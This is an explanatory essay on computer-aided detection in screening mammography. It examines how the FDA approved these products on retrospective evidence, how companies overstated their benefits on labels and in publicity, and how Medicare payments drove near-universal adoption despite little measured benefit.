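# Regulatory clearance versus real-world benefit as evidence that an AI system is safe

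## How screening mammograms are read and what computer-aided detection added

Computer-aided detection (CAD) is software that marks possible signs of disease on a medical image for a doctor to look at again. It first came into wide use in breast screening, where radiologists examine breast X-rays (mammograms) of women without symptoms. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, approved the first screening CAD product in June 1998. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, paid clinics extra for using it. Use of CAD with American digital screening mammograms rose from 5% in 2003 to 83% in 2012, according to *Computer-Aided Detection for Breast Cancer Screening in Clinical Settings* (Masud, Al-Rei and Lokker, 2019).

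When researchers compared ordinary clinics with and without computer-aided detection (CAD), they found little or no improvement in how accurately radiologists read mammograms. The software had passed the FDA's most demanding review, insurers had paid for it, and radiologists had used it on millions of women, but nobody could measure a benefit to them. Developers and regulators now rely on similar evidence for other AI systems: good results in tests before release, wide adoption, and long use without reports of harm. To judge what such evidence was worth for CAD, it helps to know how radiologists read mammograms, what the software contributed, and exactly what the FDA had decided.

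### From screening to diagnosis

A standard screening examination produces four images, one from above and one from the side for each breast. A radiologist checks them for masses, tiny calcium deposits and distorted tissue. If nothing looks suspicious, the woman gets a normal result and returns when her next screen is due. If something does, the clinic recalls her for further tests, usually more detailed X-rays or an ultrasound. If doubt remains after those, a doctor takes a biopsy, a small sample of tissue that a pathologist examines under a microscope. Most women who are recalled turn out not to have cancer.

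In the United States, one radiologist normally reads each mammogram. Most European programmes use double reading, in which two readers assess each mammogram and a third reader or a joint discussion settles disagreements. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* (de Vries, Staff and colleagues, 2023) analysed 83,265 double-read examinations from north-east Scotland, where the screening service invites women aged 50 to 70 every three years. The service recalled 4.4% of the women and found 8.6 cancers per 1,000. The two readings were not fully independent, because the second reader could look up the first reader's opinion, and inexperienced second readers tended to agree with experienced colleagues.

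A second reader is useful because readers disagree about many cancers. In *Screening-detected breast cancers*, a study of just over a million screenings in Norway, the two readers disagreed on 5.3% of screenings, which accounted for 23.6% of the cancers detected. Double reading raises cancer detection by 5 to 17%, according to a Swedish review by Azavedo, Zackrisson and colleagues (2012), *Is single reading with computer-aided detection (CAD) as good as double reading*. A second reading also takes another specialist's time, and breast radiologists are scarce, so part of CAD's appeal was that software might do some of the second reader's work.

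### The measures, with 10,000 women

Suppose that 10,000 women attend screening and that about 50 of them have breast cancer. Suppose also that the radiologists have a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 91%. Sensitivity is the share of women with cancer whose mammogram the radiologist reads as positive. Specificity is the share of women without cancer whose mammogram the radiologist reads as negative. In whole numbers of women, the results are:

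| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive reading | 43 | 895 | 938 |
| Negative reading | 7 | 9,055 | 9,062 |
| Total | 50 | 9,950 | 10,000 |

The recall rate, the share of screened women whom the clinic calls back, is 9.4%. The positive predictive value, the share of positive readings that turn out to be cancer, is about 4.5%, or one woman in 22. In the Scottish service it was close to one in five. European guidelines advise a recall rate of no more than 5%, and the Scottish women were also older and were screened less often than many American women, so more of them had a cancer to find.

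If 10,000 women are screened and 50 of them have cancer, lowering specificity by one percentage point means recalling about 100 more healthy women, while raising sensitivity by one point means finding only half a cancer more on average. Sensitivity is also much harder to estimate, because it is based on the 50 women with cancer and specificity on the 9,950 without it. A study needs hundreds of thousands of mammograms to detect a modest change in sensitivity with any confidence.

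The seven missed cancers come to light only later, often because the woman notices a lump. A cancer diagnosed after a negative screen and before the next one is due is called an interval cancer. Many interval cancers are not the result of a reader's mistake. *Screen-detected and interval breast cancer after concordant and discordant interpretations* reports that experts can see 20 to 25% of interval cancers on the earlier mammogram when they look back knowing where the tumour later appeared. The rest grew quickly or did not show on the mammogram.

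A clinic can count recalls the same week, but to count interval cancers it has to follow women for a year or more and match its records to a cancer registry. This probably has some influence on what programmes track. *Test performance metrics for breast, cervical, colon, and lung cancer screening* reviewed eleven breast screening guidelines. All of them recommended monitoring the recall rate, but only seven recommended monitoring the interval cancer rate, although the review lists interval cancers among the outcomes of direct importance to patients.

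The 43 detected cancers are not equally dangerous either. Some will be ductal carcinoma in situ (DCIS), an early, non-invasive cancer in the milk ducts that may never become a threat. The review *Artificial Intelligence Applications in Breast Imaging* cites American Cancer Society figures of over 50,000 new US cases of DCIS and nearly 300,000 of invasive breast cancer for 2023. Researchers usually count both as cancer, so a tool that finds more DCIS but no more invasive cancer will still raise sensitivity.

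Sensitivity and specificity also depend on how readily a radiologist recalls women. Recalling every woman would take no skill and give a sensitivity of 100% and a specificity of zero. To separate skill from caution, researchers draw a receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve, which plots sensitivity against the share of healthy women recalled, for every threshold the radiologist might use. The area under this curve is the probability that the radiologist rates a mammogram with cancer as more suspicious than one without. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect discrimination gives 1. If software only makes a radiologist more cautious, the radiologist finds more cancers but also recalls more healthy women, which is a move along the same curve. The area increases only if the radiologist gets better at telling the two groups apart.

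### How screening CAD worked

The first product was the ImageChecker M1000, from the Californian company R2 Technology. It was built for X-ray film. Hardin (1999), in *Computer-aided diagnosis becomes a reality in mammography*, described its workings, and the FDA set out how radiologists were to use it. The steps were:

1. A technician feeds the film into a laser scanner, which turns it into a digital image.
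2. The software looks for microcalcifications, the tiny calcium deposits that appear as bright specks. Where it finds three or more within about 2.5 millimetres, it places a triangle.
3. It searches separately for masses, which are larger bright patches, and for bright lines radiating from a centre, which make cancer more likely. A neural network, trained on hundreds of mammograms from known cases, weighs these features. If the score passes a set threshold, the software places an asterisk.
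4. The radiologist reads the original film in the usual way, without any marks.
5. The radiologist then switches on the marks, which appear on monitors above the film, looks again at each marked area on the film itself, and decides whether to recall the woman.

The computer took about four minutes over each woman's four images. Later versions worked directly on digital mammograms, which removed the scanning step.

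The FDA's approval included the order of steps 4 and 5. The approval order in the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* database describes a system that marks regions "after the initial reading" to help the radiologist minimise "observational oversights". FDA guidance on *Clinical Performance Assessment* (2022) distinguishes this second-read use from concurrent use, where the marks are visible from the start. The review *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* explains that the radiologist also had to remain suspicious of an area even if the software left it unmarked, because CAD does not mark every suspicious area.

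A radiologist who followed these instructions could add recalls because of CAD but could not cancel any, so sensitivity could only rise or stay the same, and specificity could only fall or stay the same. In double reading, by contrast, a third reader or a consensus meeting can overrule a recall. Studies have found that, compared with a single reader, double reading lowers recall rates when it includes a consensus step and raises them when it does not.

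When it announced the approval, the FDA (1998) estimated that American screening missed about 20 cancers for every 80 it found. In about half of the missed cases the radiologist had overlooked the signs, and in the rest the signs looked benign. Marks are best suited to correcting oversights, which would account for three or four of the seven missed cancers in the example. When a cancer looks benign, the radiologist may well return to the marked spot and dismiss it again. R2's chairman was more optimistic and told Hardin that the system had the potential to recover about 80% of the cancers physicians missed, or five or six of the seven. But that depends on radiologists acting on the right marks.

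On average the software put two false marks on each examination, and it made 400 false marks for every true one, according to figures that Azavedo and colleagues cite. For the 10,000 women in the example, this means about 20,000 false marks and 50 true ones, and most of the true ones would be on cancers that the radiologist had already seen. Radiologists learned to dismiss marks, and in one study in *Modern Breast Cancer Detection* they rejected 97.4% of them. At that rate they would still accept about 520 marks in the example, ten times the number of cancers, though some of those marks would concern women already due for recall.

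The software also detected some signs of cancer much better than others. It marked 98 to 99% of cancers that showed as microcalcifications, but only 15 to 20% of cancers found at screening appear that way. For masses and other signs, its sensitivity ranged from 89% down to 50% in some studies. Makers could raise sensitivity by lowering the threshold, but this also produced more false marks. Microcalcifications are a common sign of DCIS, so the software worked best on the cancers for which the benefit of early detection is least certain.

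Checking the marks also took time. In a 2010 study of five radiologists, summarised by Masud and colleagues, CAD added an average of 23 seconds to each reading and changed the radiologist's conclusion in 5 of 267 cases.

### Approval and clearance

The FDA has two main routes to market for medical devices that carry more than a low risk, and people often confuse them. Premarket approval (PMA) is for the highest-risk devices (Class III). The FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* guidance page calls it the most stringent type of device application. The manufacturer must supply enough valid scientific evidence to assure the agency that the device is safe and effective for its intended use.

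Most moderate-risk devices go through 510(k) clearance instead. The FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)* page explains that the manufacturer must show that its device is "substantially equivalent" to one already lawfully on the market, known as the predicate. Both devices must have the same intended use. If the technology differs, the differences must not raise new kinds of safety questions, and the manufacturer must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. Because the test is relative, if nobody has shown that the predicate helps patients, equivalence to it does not show that the new device does. Federal rules also forbid companies to present clearance as approval. The regulation reproduced in FindLaw's *Misbranding by reference to premarket notification* states that clearance "does not in any way denote official approval".

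The FDA received R2's application for the ImageChecker in December 1997 and approved the device on 26 June 1998. Approval is a stricter procedure than 510(k) clearance, to which the FDA moved mammography CAD only in 2020. A lighter review of the first product therefore cannot explain whatever went wrong with screening CAD.

The meaning of the approval depends on how the law defines "safe" and "effective". Under the regulation (FDA, 2012), a device is safe when its probable benefits to health outweigh its probable risks and it carries no unreasonable risk of illness or injury. It is effective when it gives "clinically significant results" in a significant portion of the people it is meant for. Both judgements concern the device's intended use. According to FDA guidance on weighing benefits and risks, agency staff check whether the data support the manufacturer's claims. The claim for the ImageChecker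 was that it drew attention to areas a radiologist might have overlooked, not that it reduced deaths from breast cancer.

Under the same regulation, reports of significant human experience with a marketed device can count as valid scientific evidence. Isolated case reports and "random experience" cannot show that a device is safe or effective, but the FDA may use them to identify a device whose safety is in question.

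### Three meanings of "safe"

In everyday use, "safe" can stand for three different claims, and each needs its own evidence.

Screening CAD easily met the standard of causing no direct injury. It worked on images the clinic had already taken, so it added no radiation and had no physical contact with patients. Incident reports are a reasonable way to check such a claim, because people tend to notice a burn or an overdose and can trace it to a machine.

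**The system does not make care worse** than it would have been without the software. If CAD leads a clinic to recall 100 more healthy women and finds no additional cancer, care has become worse, although nothing malfunctioned. The women have extra tests, some have biopsies, and many have an anxious few weeks. They are unlikely to file complaints about the software, since each recall looks like ordinary caution by a radiologist. The harm shows only when someone compares recall rates and cancer detection with and without CAD.

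**The system makes people better off.** For a screening tool, this means fewer deaths from breast cancer, or at least cancers found early enough to need gentler treatment. The legal definition of safety partly covers this claim because it weighs benefits against risks, but "probable" benefits can be inferred from other measures. Researchers mostly had to rely on surrogate outcomes, which stand in for what patients care about. Azavedo and colleagues treated survival as the ultimate outcome when they compared one radiologist using CAD with two radiologists. In 2012, fourteen years after the approval, they found no randomised trial that had measured survival, so they used cancer detection and recall rates instead.

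## What the FDA's approval rested on, 1998–2002

When R2 Technology was developing the ImageChecker, there was no settled way to test software that helps a doctor interpret an image. The FDA held a public workshop on the question in January 1996, where opinions differed widely (FDA, 1996). David Zahniser of Cytyc, a company working on cervical smear tests, argued that a trial should contain no more disease than routine practice does, because a high share of disease affects how alert the participants are. He also wanted a comparison group without the device, since people take more care in a trial. Paul Krieger of Corning Clinical Laboratories, a large testing company, warned that marketing could push laboratories to adopt new products before the efficacy data were complete. He suggested that the FDA could require studies after approval. However, another view raised in the afternoon discussion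 was that a device that only aids a diagnosis should not have to meet the standard for a device that makes one.

Robert Schmidt of the University of Chicago, where R2's technology originated, presented early results for mammograms. Among the first 1,149 patients in his clinic's test, the software identified 86% of the cancers that screening detected. In other studies, it identified about half of the cancers that radiologists had missed. Only the lower figure is relevant to the software's benefit, because radiologists had found the cancers counted in the higher figure without its help. The companies that later applied to the FDA therefore focused their main studies on missed cancers.

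### The approval of the ImageChecker

The FDA referred R2's application to its Radiological Devices Panel, a committee of outside experts. The panel met only once between the application and the approval, on 11 May 1998, according to the FDA's list of its meetings. It endorsed the product unanimously, according to *R2's ImageChecker CAD Unanimously Endorsed By Radiology Panel* in The Gray Sheet, a device-industry newsletter. William Sacks, an FDA medical officer, told the panel that the system could mark 31 to 44% more potentially positive mammograms for further review than radiologists were then identifying.

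The FDA approved the device on 26 June. In its announcement, the agency said the device had improved radiologists' detection from about 80 cancers in 100 to almost 88. It based the approval on R2's own clinical studies, which covered more than 40,000 mammograms, and on the panel's recommendation. The FDA attributed about ten missed cancers in every 100 to oversight, so a gain of eight would be most of those.

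R2 listed the system at $179,500. Edward Sickles, head of breast imaging at the University of California, San Francisco, called it "measurably better than nothing, but not as good as another radiologist" in Diagnostic Imaging's *R2 garners PMA approval from FDA for ImageChecker CAD workstation* (1998). According to the same article, R2 chose the premarket approval route partly because it hoped that competitors would then have to do the same and that some could not afford to.

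The FDA wanted more data from R2 after the approval. In February 1999 it approved the protocol for a post-approval study of the ImageChecker, according to Beudamed's *Analyzer, Medical Image*, a copy of the agency's device records. The entry doesn't include the study's design or results.

### Looking back at earlier mammograms

R2's main published evidence was a study in the journal *Radiology* in May 2000. AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology highlights journal study* (2000) reported that the company promoted it as covering more than 1,000 cancers from a pool of nearly 300,000 screening mammograms.

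In *Potential contribution of computer-aided detection to the sensitivity of screening mammography*, Warren Burhenne, Wood and colleagues (2000) collected 1,083 screening mammograms on which radiologists at 13 facilities had detected a cancer. For 427 of these, they also obtained the woman's previous screening mammogram. The cancer was visible in hindsight on 286 of the 427 earlier mammograms (67%). Panels of radiologists reviewed those 286 blind, and the researchers used their readings to class 115 (27% of the 427) as warranting recall. The software had correctly marked 89 of the 115 (77%).

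From these numbers, Warren Burhenne and colleagues estimated that the original radiologists had missed 21% of cancers (115 of 542). They concluded that CAD could have reduced this miss rate by 77%.

But the 77% figure is correct only if radiologists would have recalled every woman whose cancer the software marked. In this part of the study, the panels judged the images, the software marked them separately, and the researchers counted the cases where the two agreed. Nobody read a mammogram with the software's help. A radiologist in a clinic has to pick out the useful mark from several false ones and trust it. The study also began with cancers that screening had found, so it left out interval cancers.

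The researchers also measured how often 14 radiologists recalled women before and after their clinics installed the system. The recall rate was 8.3% before and 7.6% after, and the researchers reported no significant increase. This is less reassuring than it looks, because some other change could have hidden an increase caused by the software. When radiologists follow the instructions, the software's marks can only add recalls, so something else probably lowered the rate, such as a different mix of women or a change in the radiologists' general caution.

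### A label claim and its correction

R2 used its results to estimate how many more cancers its product could help find early, and the estimate changed several times. The company's own figures appeared in Hardin's article, in Diagnostic Imaging's *New version of R2 Technology's CAD system clears FDA* (2000) and in AuntMinnie's *R2 Technology hits million mark* (2001). The FDA approved two different figures for the label.

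| Date | Claimed benefit of the ImageChecker | Type of claim | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 1999 | 12,800 more cancers for every 100,000 that screening detects | Company | Hardin |
| 10 May 2000 | 14,200 more per 100,000 | Company | Diagnostic Imaging |
| 16 May 2000 | 30,500 more per 100,000 | FDA-approved label | Beudamed |
| March 2001 | Up to 20,500 more per 100,000 | Company | AuntMinnie |
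| February 2002 | Earlier detection of up to 23.4% of cancers in women with a recent earlier mammogram | FDA-approved label | Beudamed |

Better software explains some of the change in the figures. R2 tested version 2.2 on the data from its original trial and reported that it marked 98% of microcalcifications and 86% of masses, with 20% fewer marks overall. But a new version cannot explain why the company's publicity and its label gave figures that differed by a factor of two within a week of each other.

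The FDA approved the correction on 11 February 2002, six days after R2 applied for it. The old label stated that for every 100,000 cancers detected by screening, the ImageChecker "could result in early detection of an additional 30,500 breast cancers". The new label described earlier detection of "up to 23.4%" of the cancers that screening already detects (95% confidence interval 19.4 to 27.4%). According to the FDA's wording in Beudamed, this claim applied only to women who had also had a screening mammogram 9 to 24 months before.

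The word "additional" had been misleading because it suggested cancers that would otherwise go undetected. Every woman in this kind of study was diagnosed anyway, and the software could at most have made the diagnosis earlier. The new wording also excluded women with no recent mammogram, since there was no earlier image for the software to mark.

This second change greatly affects the size of the benefit. The corrected figure of 23.4% and its confidence interval are consistent with 100 cancers out of 427, the number of earlier mammograms that Warren Burhenne and colleagues collected, although the FDA record does not give the calculation. As a share of all 1,083 cancers in the study, 100 is only about 9%. That may be too low, because some of the other women may have had earlier mammograms that the researchers could not obtain, but applying 23.4% to everyone would be unreasonable.

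### MammoReader: the calculation in full

The most complete account of the method is for a rival product, MammoReader, from Intelligent Systems Software of Florida. The FDA approved it on 15 January 2002, before the company had sold it anywhere. Innolitics' database entry *SECOND LOOK* contains the agency's summary of the evidence, but lists MammoReader under the name of another CAD product.

The company collected the cases of 327 women with breast cancer from six clinical sites. Each woman had an earlier screening mammogram, taken up to 31 months before the one linked to her diagnosis, that a radiologist had read as negative. The company excluded women whose earlier report had mentioned the lesion. Three experienced radiologists independently assessed each case with both mammograms and both reports, so they knew where the cancer was. They judged whether the lesion was visible on the earlier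 mammogram and whether it would have justified a recall if someone had drawn attention to it. The summary uses the word "actionable" for such a lesion.

The radiologists often disagreed, so the company weighted each case by the share of the three who considered it actionable:

| Radiologists who judged the lesion actionable | Cases | Weight | Weighted cases | Marked by MammoReader | Weighted marked cases |
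|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 3 | 53 | 1 | 53.0 | 39 | 39.0 |
| 2 of 3 | 56 | 2/3 | 37.3 | 41 | 27.3 |
| 1 of 3 | 56 | 1/3 | 18.7 | 26 | 8.7 |
| Total | 165 | | 109 | 106 | 75 |

The software marked 75 of the 109 actionable cancers, or 69%. Dividing 75 by all 327 cases gives the headline figure that 23% of these women could have had their cancer discovered earlier. The 14-month gain is the average time between the two mammograms in the cases counted.

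The weights represent the chance that a radiologist would recall the woman after seeing the mark. This is a sensible way to handle disagreement, but the result depends heavily on the weighting. The figure would have been 12% if the company had counted only the lesions that all three radiologists considered actionable, and 32% if it had counted every lesion that at least one did. The software did better on the more obvious cancers, marking 74% of those that all three considered actionable and 46% of those that only one did.

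All these figures rest on the assumption that a radiologist in a clinic would respond to a mark the same way as an expert who already knows the diagnosis. The FDA warned in its conclusions that the percentage "may be overestimated" because the radiologists had made unblinded, retrospective judgements. It added that the study "was not designed to measure the percentage of additional cancers" that the software would detect in a screening population.

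The company studied recalls separately. It took 300 consecutive routine screening examinations from one site and had ten radiologists read all of them, each reading half with MammoReader and half without. The radiologists always completed their ordinary reading first, and only then learned whether they would see marks. This gave 1,500 readings of each kind:

- Without the software, the radiologists recalled 226 times, a rate of 15.1%.
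- With it, they recalled 271 times, a rate of 18.1%.

The relative increase in the recall rate was 20% (95% confidence interval 6.6% to 32.9%). The change varied widely between radiologists. One radiologist's rate rose from 19% to 30%, while three recalled fewer women with the software than without it. Each radiologist read different examinations with and without marks, so some of this variation must be chance. Four of the ten radiologists noted recalls that they attributed to MammoReader, nine in all, though notes were optional.

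The FDA called the increase in recalls "acceptable considering the improvement in earlier detection", but the evidence on recalls and on earlier detection came from different studies. The study of missed cancers included no healthy women. Almost none of the women in the recall study had cancer, since at a rate of five cancers per 1,000 women, a group of 300 would be expected to include one or two cases. A rise of three percentage points means about 300 more recalls per 10,000 women screened, and neither study could show how many more cancers those recalls would find. Nor could anyone use the results to draw a pair of ROC curves and distinguish greater skill from greater caution.

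The FDA did not take MammoReader to its advisory panel, explaining that the information substantially duplicated what the panel had already reviewed. The FDA thus relied on the panel's earlier work for later products, without a new discussion of the method.

### Second Look: a blinded version

On 31 January 2002 the FDA approved Second Look, from CADx Medical Systems, again without consulting the panel. In the company's main study, three radiologists read 377 earlier mammograms without knowing where the cancer was, according to the FDA's *Summary of Safety and Effectiveness Data* (2002). Not telling them the location avoided one weakness of MammoReader's study. In 177 cases, at least one of the radiologists recommended further tests for the spot where doctors later diagnosed cancer.

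The software marked 62.7% of these 177 cancers. The company then weighted each marked cancer by the share of panel radiologists who had identified it, treating that share as the chance that a radiologist would act on the mark. This reduced the count to 80.3, which the company divided by 306, the upper limit on the number of cancers visible in hindsight, to get 26.2%. The company considered this a minimum, since a panel member who had merely overlooked a lesion might have recalled the woman after seeing a mark. That argument is fair, but the calculation does not account for radiologists' habit of dismissing marks.

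In a second study, ten radiologists read 3,946 routine mammograms, recorded their decisions, and then looked at each one again with the software's marks. Recommendations for further tests rose from 657 to 677 (16.6% to 17.2%). The summary describes the increase as statistically insignificant because the confidence intervals for the two rates overlap. That comparison would suit two separate groups of women, but here both rates come from the same mammograms. The increase of 20 was small but real. The summary doesn't report how many of those 20 women had cancer, which would have shown whether the marks helped.

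The same radiologists had recommended further tests for only 13.3% of women in the months before the study. Their rate was higher during the study, even before they looked at any marks. This may be an example of people behaving differently in trials, as Zahniser had warned in 1996, although the women in the two periods may also have differed.

The conclusions in the two summaries are worded very differently. The FDA wrote that with MammoReader, women "could have had their cancers discovered earlier". The Second Look summary states that use of the system "led to a clinically significant reduction in missed cancers", although no radiologist had used it on the mammograms in question. In October 2002 the FDA approved a similar claim for the ImageChecker, a reduction of at least 33.6%, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 beefs up software, workflow capabilities* (2002). The Second Look study was published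 as *Improvement in sensitivity of screening mammography with computer-aided detection* (2003). A radiologist who read only these claims would reasonably have concluded that somebody had observed the improvement in use.

### Whether the evidence was adequate

By law, the FDA needed "reasonable assurance" that the products were safe and effective, which is less than proof. Under its regulation, evidence of effectiveness should come mainly from well-controlled investigations, which need a clear objective, a way of choosing subjects that limits bias, and a comparison with a control. The agency may rely on weaker valid scientific evidence if it considers that evidence sufficient and the requirement for well-controlled investigations is not reasonably applicable to the device. Such evidence includes partially controlled studies, objective trials without matched controls, and well-documented case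 histories by qualified experts.

The U.S. Code ties this judgement to the manufacturer's claims. When the agency relies on such other evidence, qualified experts must be able to conclude from it that the device will have the effect it "purports or is represented to have" when people use it as the label recommends. The Code also requires the agency to consider whether controls after approval could reduce the data it needs beforehand.

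There is a good case that the companies met this standard. The FDA approved their products only to help radiologists minimise oversights. Three companies had studied separate collections of mammograms and found that many cancers had been visible, and worth a recall, at an earlier screen. Their products marked 63% to 77% of those cancers. The marks could not injure anyone directly, and the measured increases in recalls looked tolerable. Double reading was the obvious alternative, but Schmidt had told the 1996 workshop that only about 5% of American practices used it.

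A randomised trial would also have been enormous. Suppose that radiologists find 4 cancers per 1,000 women without the software and 4.4 with it, in line with the FDA's figures of 80 and 88 in 100. By a standard calculation, a trial would need about 400,000 women in each group to have a good chance of detecting the difference. The FDA's advisers also had little enthusiasm for studies after approval. According to the FDA summary of a December 1999 meeting to review a digital mammography machine, the panel's members considered a post-market study a waste of time and resources.

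The evidence for approval was weak on the regulation's requirement that a device provide "clinically significant results", because for CAD these results depended on what radiologists did with the marks. For a woman to benefit, the radiologist has to overlook her cancer, the software has to mark it, and the radiologist has to accept that mark while rejecting the false ones. Further tests then have to confirm the cancer when it is smaller and less distinct than it would have been at its eventual diagnosis. The companies had measured how often the software marked missed cancers. They had only expert opinions from an artificial setting on how radiologists would respond to the marks, and no data on what further tests would have shown.

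A company could have tested this with about 20,000 women instead of 800,000. Radiologists made their first reading before seeing the marks, so the company could have recorded their decisions before and after the marks and followed up the women recalled because of a mark. Among 20,000 women, about 100 would have cancer. If the FDA's figures were right, radiologists would find about 80 of these cancers on their own and eight more after seeing the marks. Radiologists who know that marks are coming may read less carefully the first time, but this design would still have tested the main claim on women whose diagnosis nobody knew in advance. The Second Look recall study already used most of this design.

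The evidence therefore supported the claim that the software marks many cancers that radiologists overlook, but it was not enough to predict how many more cancers radiologists would find once they used it. The 1998 announcement and several of the later claims read as though it were. In March 2008, a decade after the first approval, the FDA asked an advisory committee to discuss, among other things, what information it needed about CAD devices "to properly assess their safety and effectiveness" (Federal Register, 2008).

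## How payment spread the technology, 2001–2016

When the FDA put that question to its advisers in 2008, radiologists were using CAD on about three-quarters of Medicare's screening mammograms. In 2001 they had used it on fewer than 5% of American screening mammograms. Such rapid adoption by specialists suggests that a tool works, but how far that holds for CAD depends on why clinics bought it and what radiologists could learn by using it.

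### Counting the spread

Published figures on CAD use seem to conflict, mostly because researchers counted different things. Rao and colleagues (2010), in *How widely is computer-aided detection used in screening and diagnostic mammography?*, counted Medicare claims. Between 2004 and 2008, the yearly number of screening mammograms rose only from 5.73 to 5.83 million, while the number with a CAD charge rose from 2.26 to 4.31 million. Fenton and colleagues also used Medicare data, covering 2001 to 2009, and The ASCO Post reported their results in *Effect of Computer-Aided Detection in Mammography Screening on Cost and DCIS Diagnosis*.

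Keen and colleagues telephoned a random sample of 400 facilities from the roughly 8,500 on the FDA's list, according to MedImaging International's *Computer-Aided Detection Overused in Mammography Screening* (2017). Radiology Business reported the shares they found.

| Period | Share with CAD | What the share counts | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2001 to 2009 | 3.5% to 79.7% | Medicare screening mammograms | The ASCO Post |
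| 2004 to 2008 | 39% to 74% | Medicare screening mammograms | Rao and colleagues |
| 2001–2002 to 2008–2009 | 3.2% to 33.1% | Women on Medicare, screened or not | Masud and colleagues |
| 2003 to 2012 | 5% to 83% | Screening mammograms that were both digital and read with CAD | Masud and colleagues |
| 2008, 2011, 2016 | 91.4%, 90.2%, 92.3% | Facilities with digital mammography | Radiology Business |

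The 33.1% figure is much lower than the others, apparently because it is a share of all the women in the study. Only about 42% of them had a screening mammogram, according to Imaging Technology News (2014), so roughly 79% of the women screened had CAD.

The rise from 5% in 2003 to 83% happened partly because clinics replaced film with digital machines and partly because radiologists began reading with CAD. The 5% comes from the Breast Cancer Surveillance Consortium, a group of regional registries that link mammograms to cancer records. It is the share of all screening mammograms that were digital and read with CAD, so it leaves out CAD on film. Medicare's figure, which includes film, was already 39% in 2004.

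Keen's figures show that nearly every clinic with a digital machine had CAD by 2008 and still did in 2016. They count the facilities that used the software, not the mammograms they read with it.

### How Medicare came to pay

R2 had sold the ImageChecker for almost three years before Medicare paid extra for it. Shortly before the payment began, the company had about 200 systems in the United States and ten in Europe, mostly at research sites, according to AuntMinnie's *R2 lays plans to enter European mammography CAD market*.

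Congress created the payment in December 2000 as part of a larger spending bill, passed in the last hours of its session, according to AuntMinnie's *Higher digital reimbursements are no help for standard mammography*. Section 104 granted an extra $15 for technology that digitises a film and then uses software to look for "possible problem areas". The Health Care Financing Administration (HCFA), which then ran Medicare, issued instructions in *Payment Revisions For Diagnostic and Screening Mammograms Performed With New Technologies* (2001), and payment began on 1 April 2001. Medicare's limit for an ordinary screening mammogram was $69.23 that year, so CAD could raise a clinic's income from each one by more than a fifth.

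Medicare's test for covering a service is whether it is "reasonable and necessary". Because Congress had written the CAD payment into law, the agency did not have to decide whether the software improved cancer detection before paying for it. A summary for the device industry, *The Medicare, Medicaid and SCHIP Benefits Improvement and Protection Act of 2000*, placed Section 104 first among the provisions that mattered to manufacturers.

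The same section raised the payment for digital mammography. The American College of Radiology, the main US professional body for radiologists, opposed equipment makers over this increase, according to Diagnostic Imaging's *Digital mammography payments bill splits vendors and ACR*. The Susan G. Komen Foundation, a breast cancer charity, supported the increase, and its senior counsel cited the technology's "amazing potential".

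In January 2002 CAD received its own billing code, and Medicare's payment rose to $17.74 per examination. AuntMinnie reported in March 2002 that $14.48 of this was for technical costs such as equipment and staff, and $3.26 was for the radiologist's work. At first the code applied only to film. From April 2003 clinics could also bill it with digital mammograms, according to CMS's *Manualization of Payment Change for Diagnostic Mammography and Diagnostic Computer Aided Detection* (2005). The document adds that CAD equipment did not need the FDA certification required of mammography facilities.

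### The cost

In 2015, researchers who wanted the extra payment to stop estimated that CAD cost the United States more than $400 million a year. By then Medicare paid roughly $7 per examination and many private insurers paid over $20. Americans have about 39 million mammograms a year, about 80% of them for screening. If radiologists use CAD on 83% of the screening mammograms, that makes 26 million examinations. The estimate is plausible because $400 million works out at about $15.50 per examination, which is between the Medicare and private rates.

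Private insurers must have paid most of this. Medicare's fees for screening CAD came to only $33.7 million in 2008, according to figures from Rao that Masud and colleagues cite. Medicare's decision still had a wide effect because some private insurers followed its example.

Fenton and colleagues estimated that CAD cost Medicare about $279 million between 2001 and 2009, including about 70 cents in later tests and treatment for every dollar in supplemental fees. The fees came to $163 million. Further tests and biopsies that the researchers attributed to CAD came to $54 million, and treatment of DCIS came to $62 million.

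### Why clinics bought CAD and kept it

A system cost $180,000 to $200,000 in 2002. A clinic that screened 20 women a day, 250 days a year, and received $17.74 for each would collect $88,700 a year, enough to pay for the system in a little over two years. At 100 women a day, it would collect about $443,000 a year, more than the price of two systems. Users told AuntMinnie that a centre broke even at 15 to 20 mammograms a day.

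Some clinics made this calculation openly. Foster & Gross, a small imaging centre in New Jersey, spent about $350,000 on two units in 2001 and based the purchase on how many Medicare patients it saw each month. It charged women $39 each if they had no cover for CAD. After six months, its chief operating officer reported a return of $63,000. She also said that women were demanding CAD, which gave clinics without it another reason to buy.

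Once a clinic had the system, using it on another examination cost very little, and switching it off would have saved a little time but lost the fee. Users estimated that it added 7 to 18 seconds of reading time. Even at the 23-second average from the 2010 study of reading times, the radiologist's $3.26 works out to about $510 an hour.

Clinics earned nothing extra for double reading, in which a second person reads the mammogram. Masud and colleagues summarise a survey of 257 American radiologists by Onega and colleagues, in which 74% thought that double reading improved cancer detection and 55% thought that CAD did. Yet more than 75% used CAD for at least some of their screening mammograms, and 72% did not use double reading at all. At least a fifth of the radiologists must therefore have used CAD without believing that it improved detection. Dartmouth's *Radiologists increasingly use computer-aided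 detection for mammography interpretation* suggests that radiologists favoured CAD because it brought in additional payment, while double reading took up more of their time.

The calculation was different for a health service that would have to pay for CAD itself. A British analysis in the same review compared one reader using CAD with two readers. CAD saved reading time, but the equipment, training and further tests cost more than this saved. It added £227 per 1,000 women in large screening units and £590 in small ones. In a Japanese analysis, however, CAD was more cost-effective than double reading, especially where many women attended.

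**The switch to digital.** Digital mammography removed the need to feed each film examination through a separate scanner for CAD. In April 2002 the FDA allowed R2's software to be part of a General Electric digital mammography machine, and Diagnostic Imaging's *CAD enters digital mammography* described the approval as a step towards making CAD routine. A clinic replacing its film equipment could now get CAD in the same purchase. About nine in ten digital facilities had CAD throughout 2008 to 2016, so much of the growth in CAD use in those years probably came from film clinics going digital rather than from digital clinics adding CAD.

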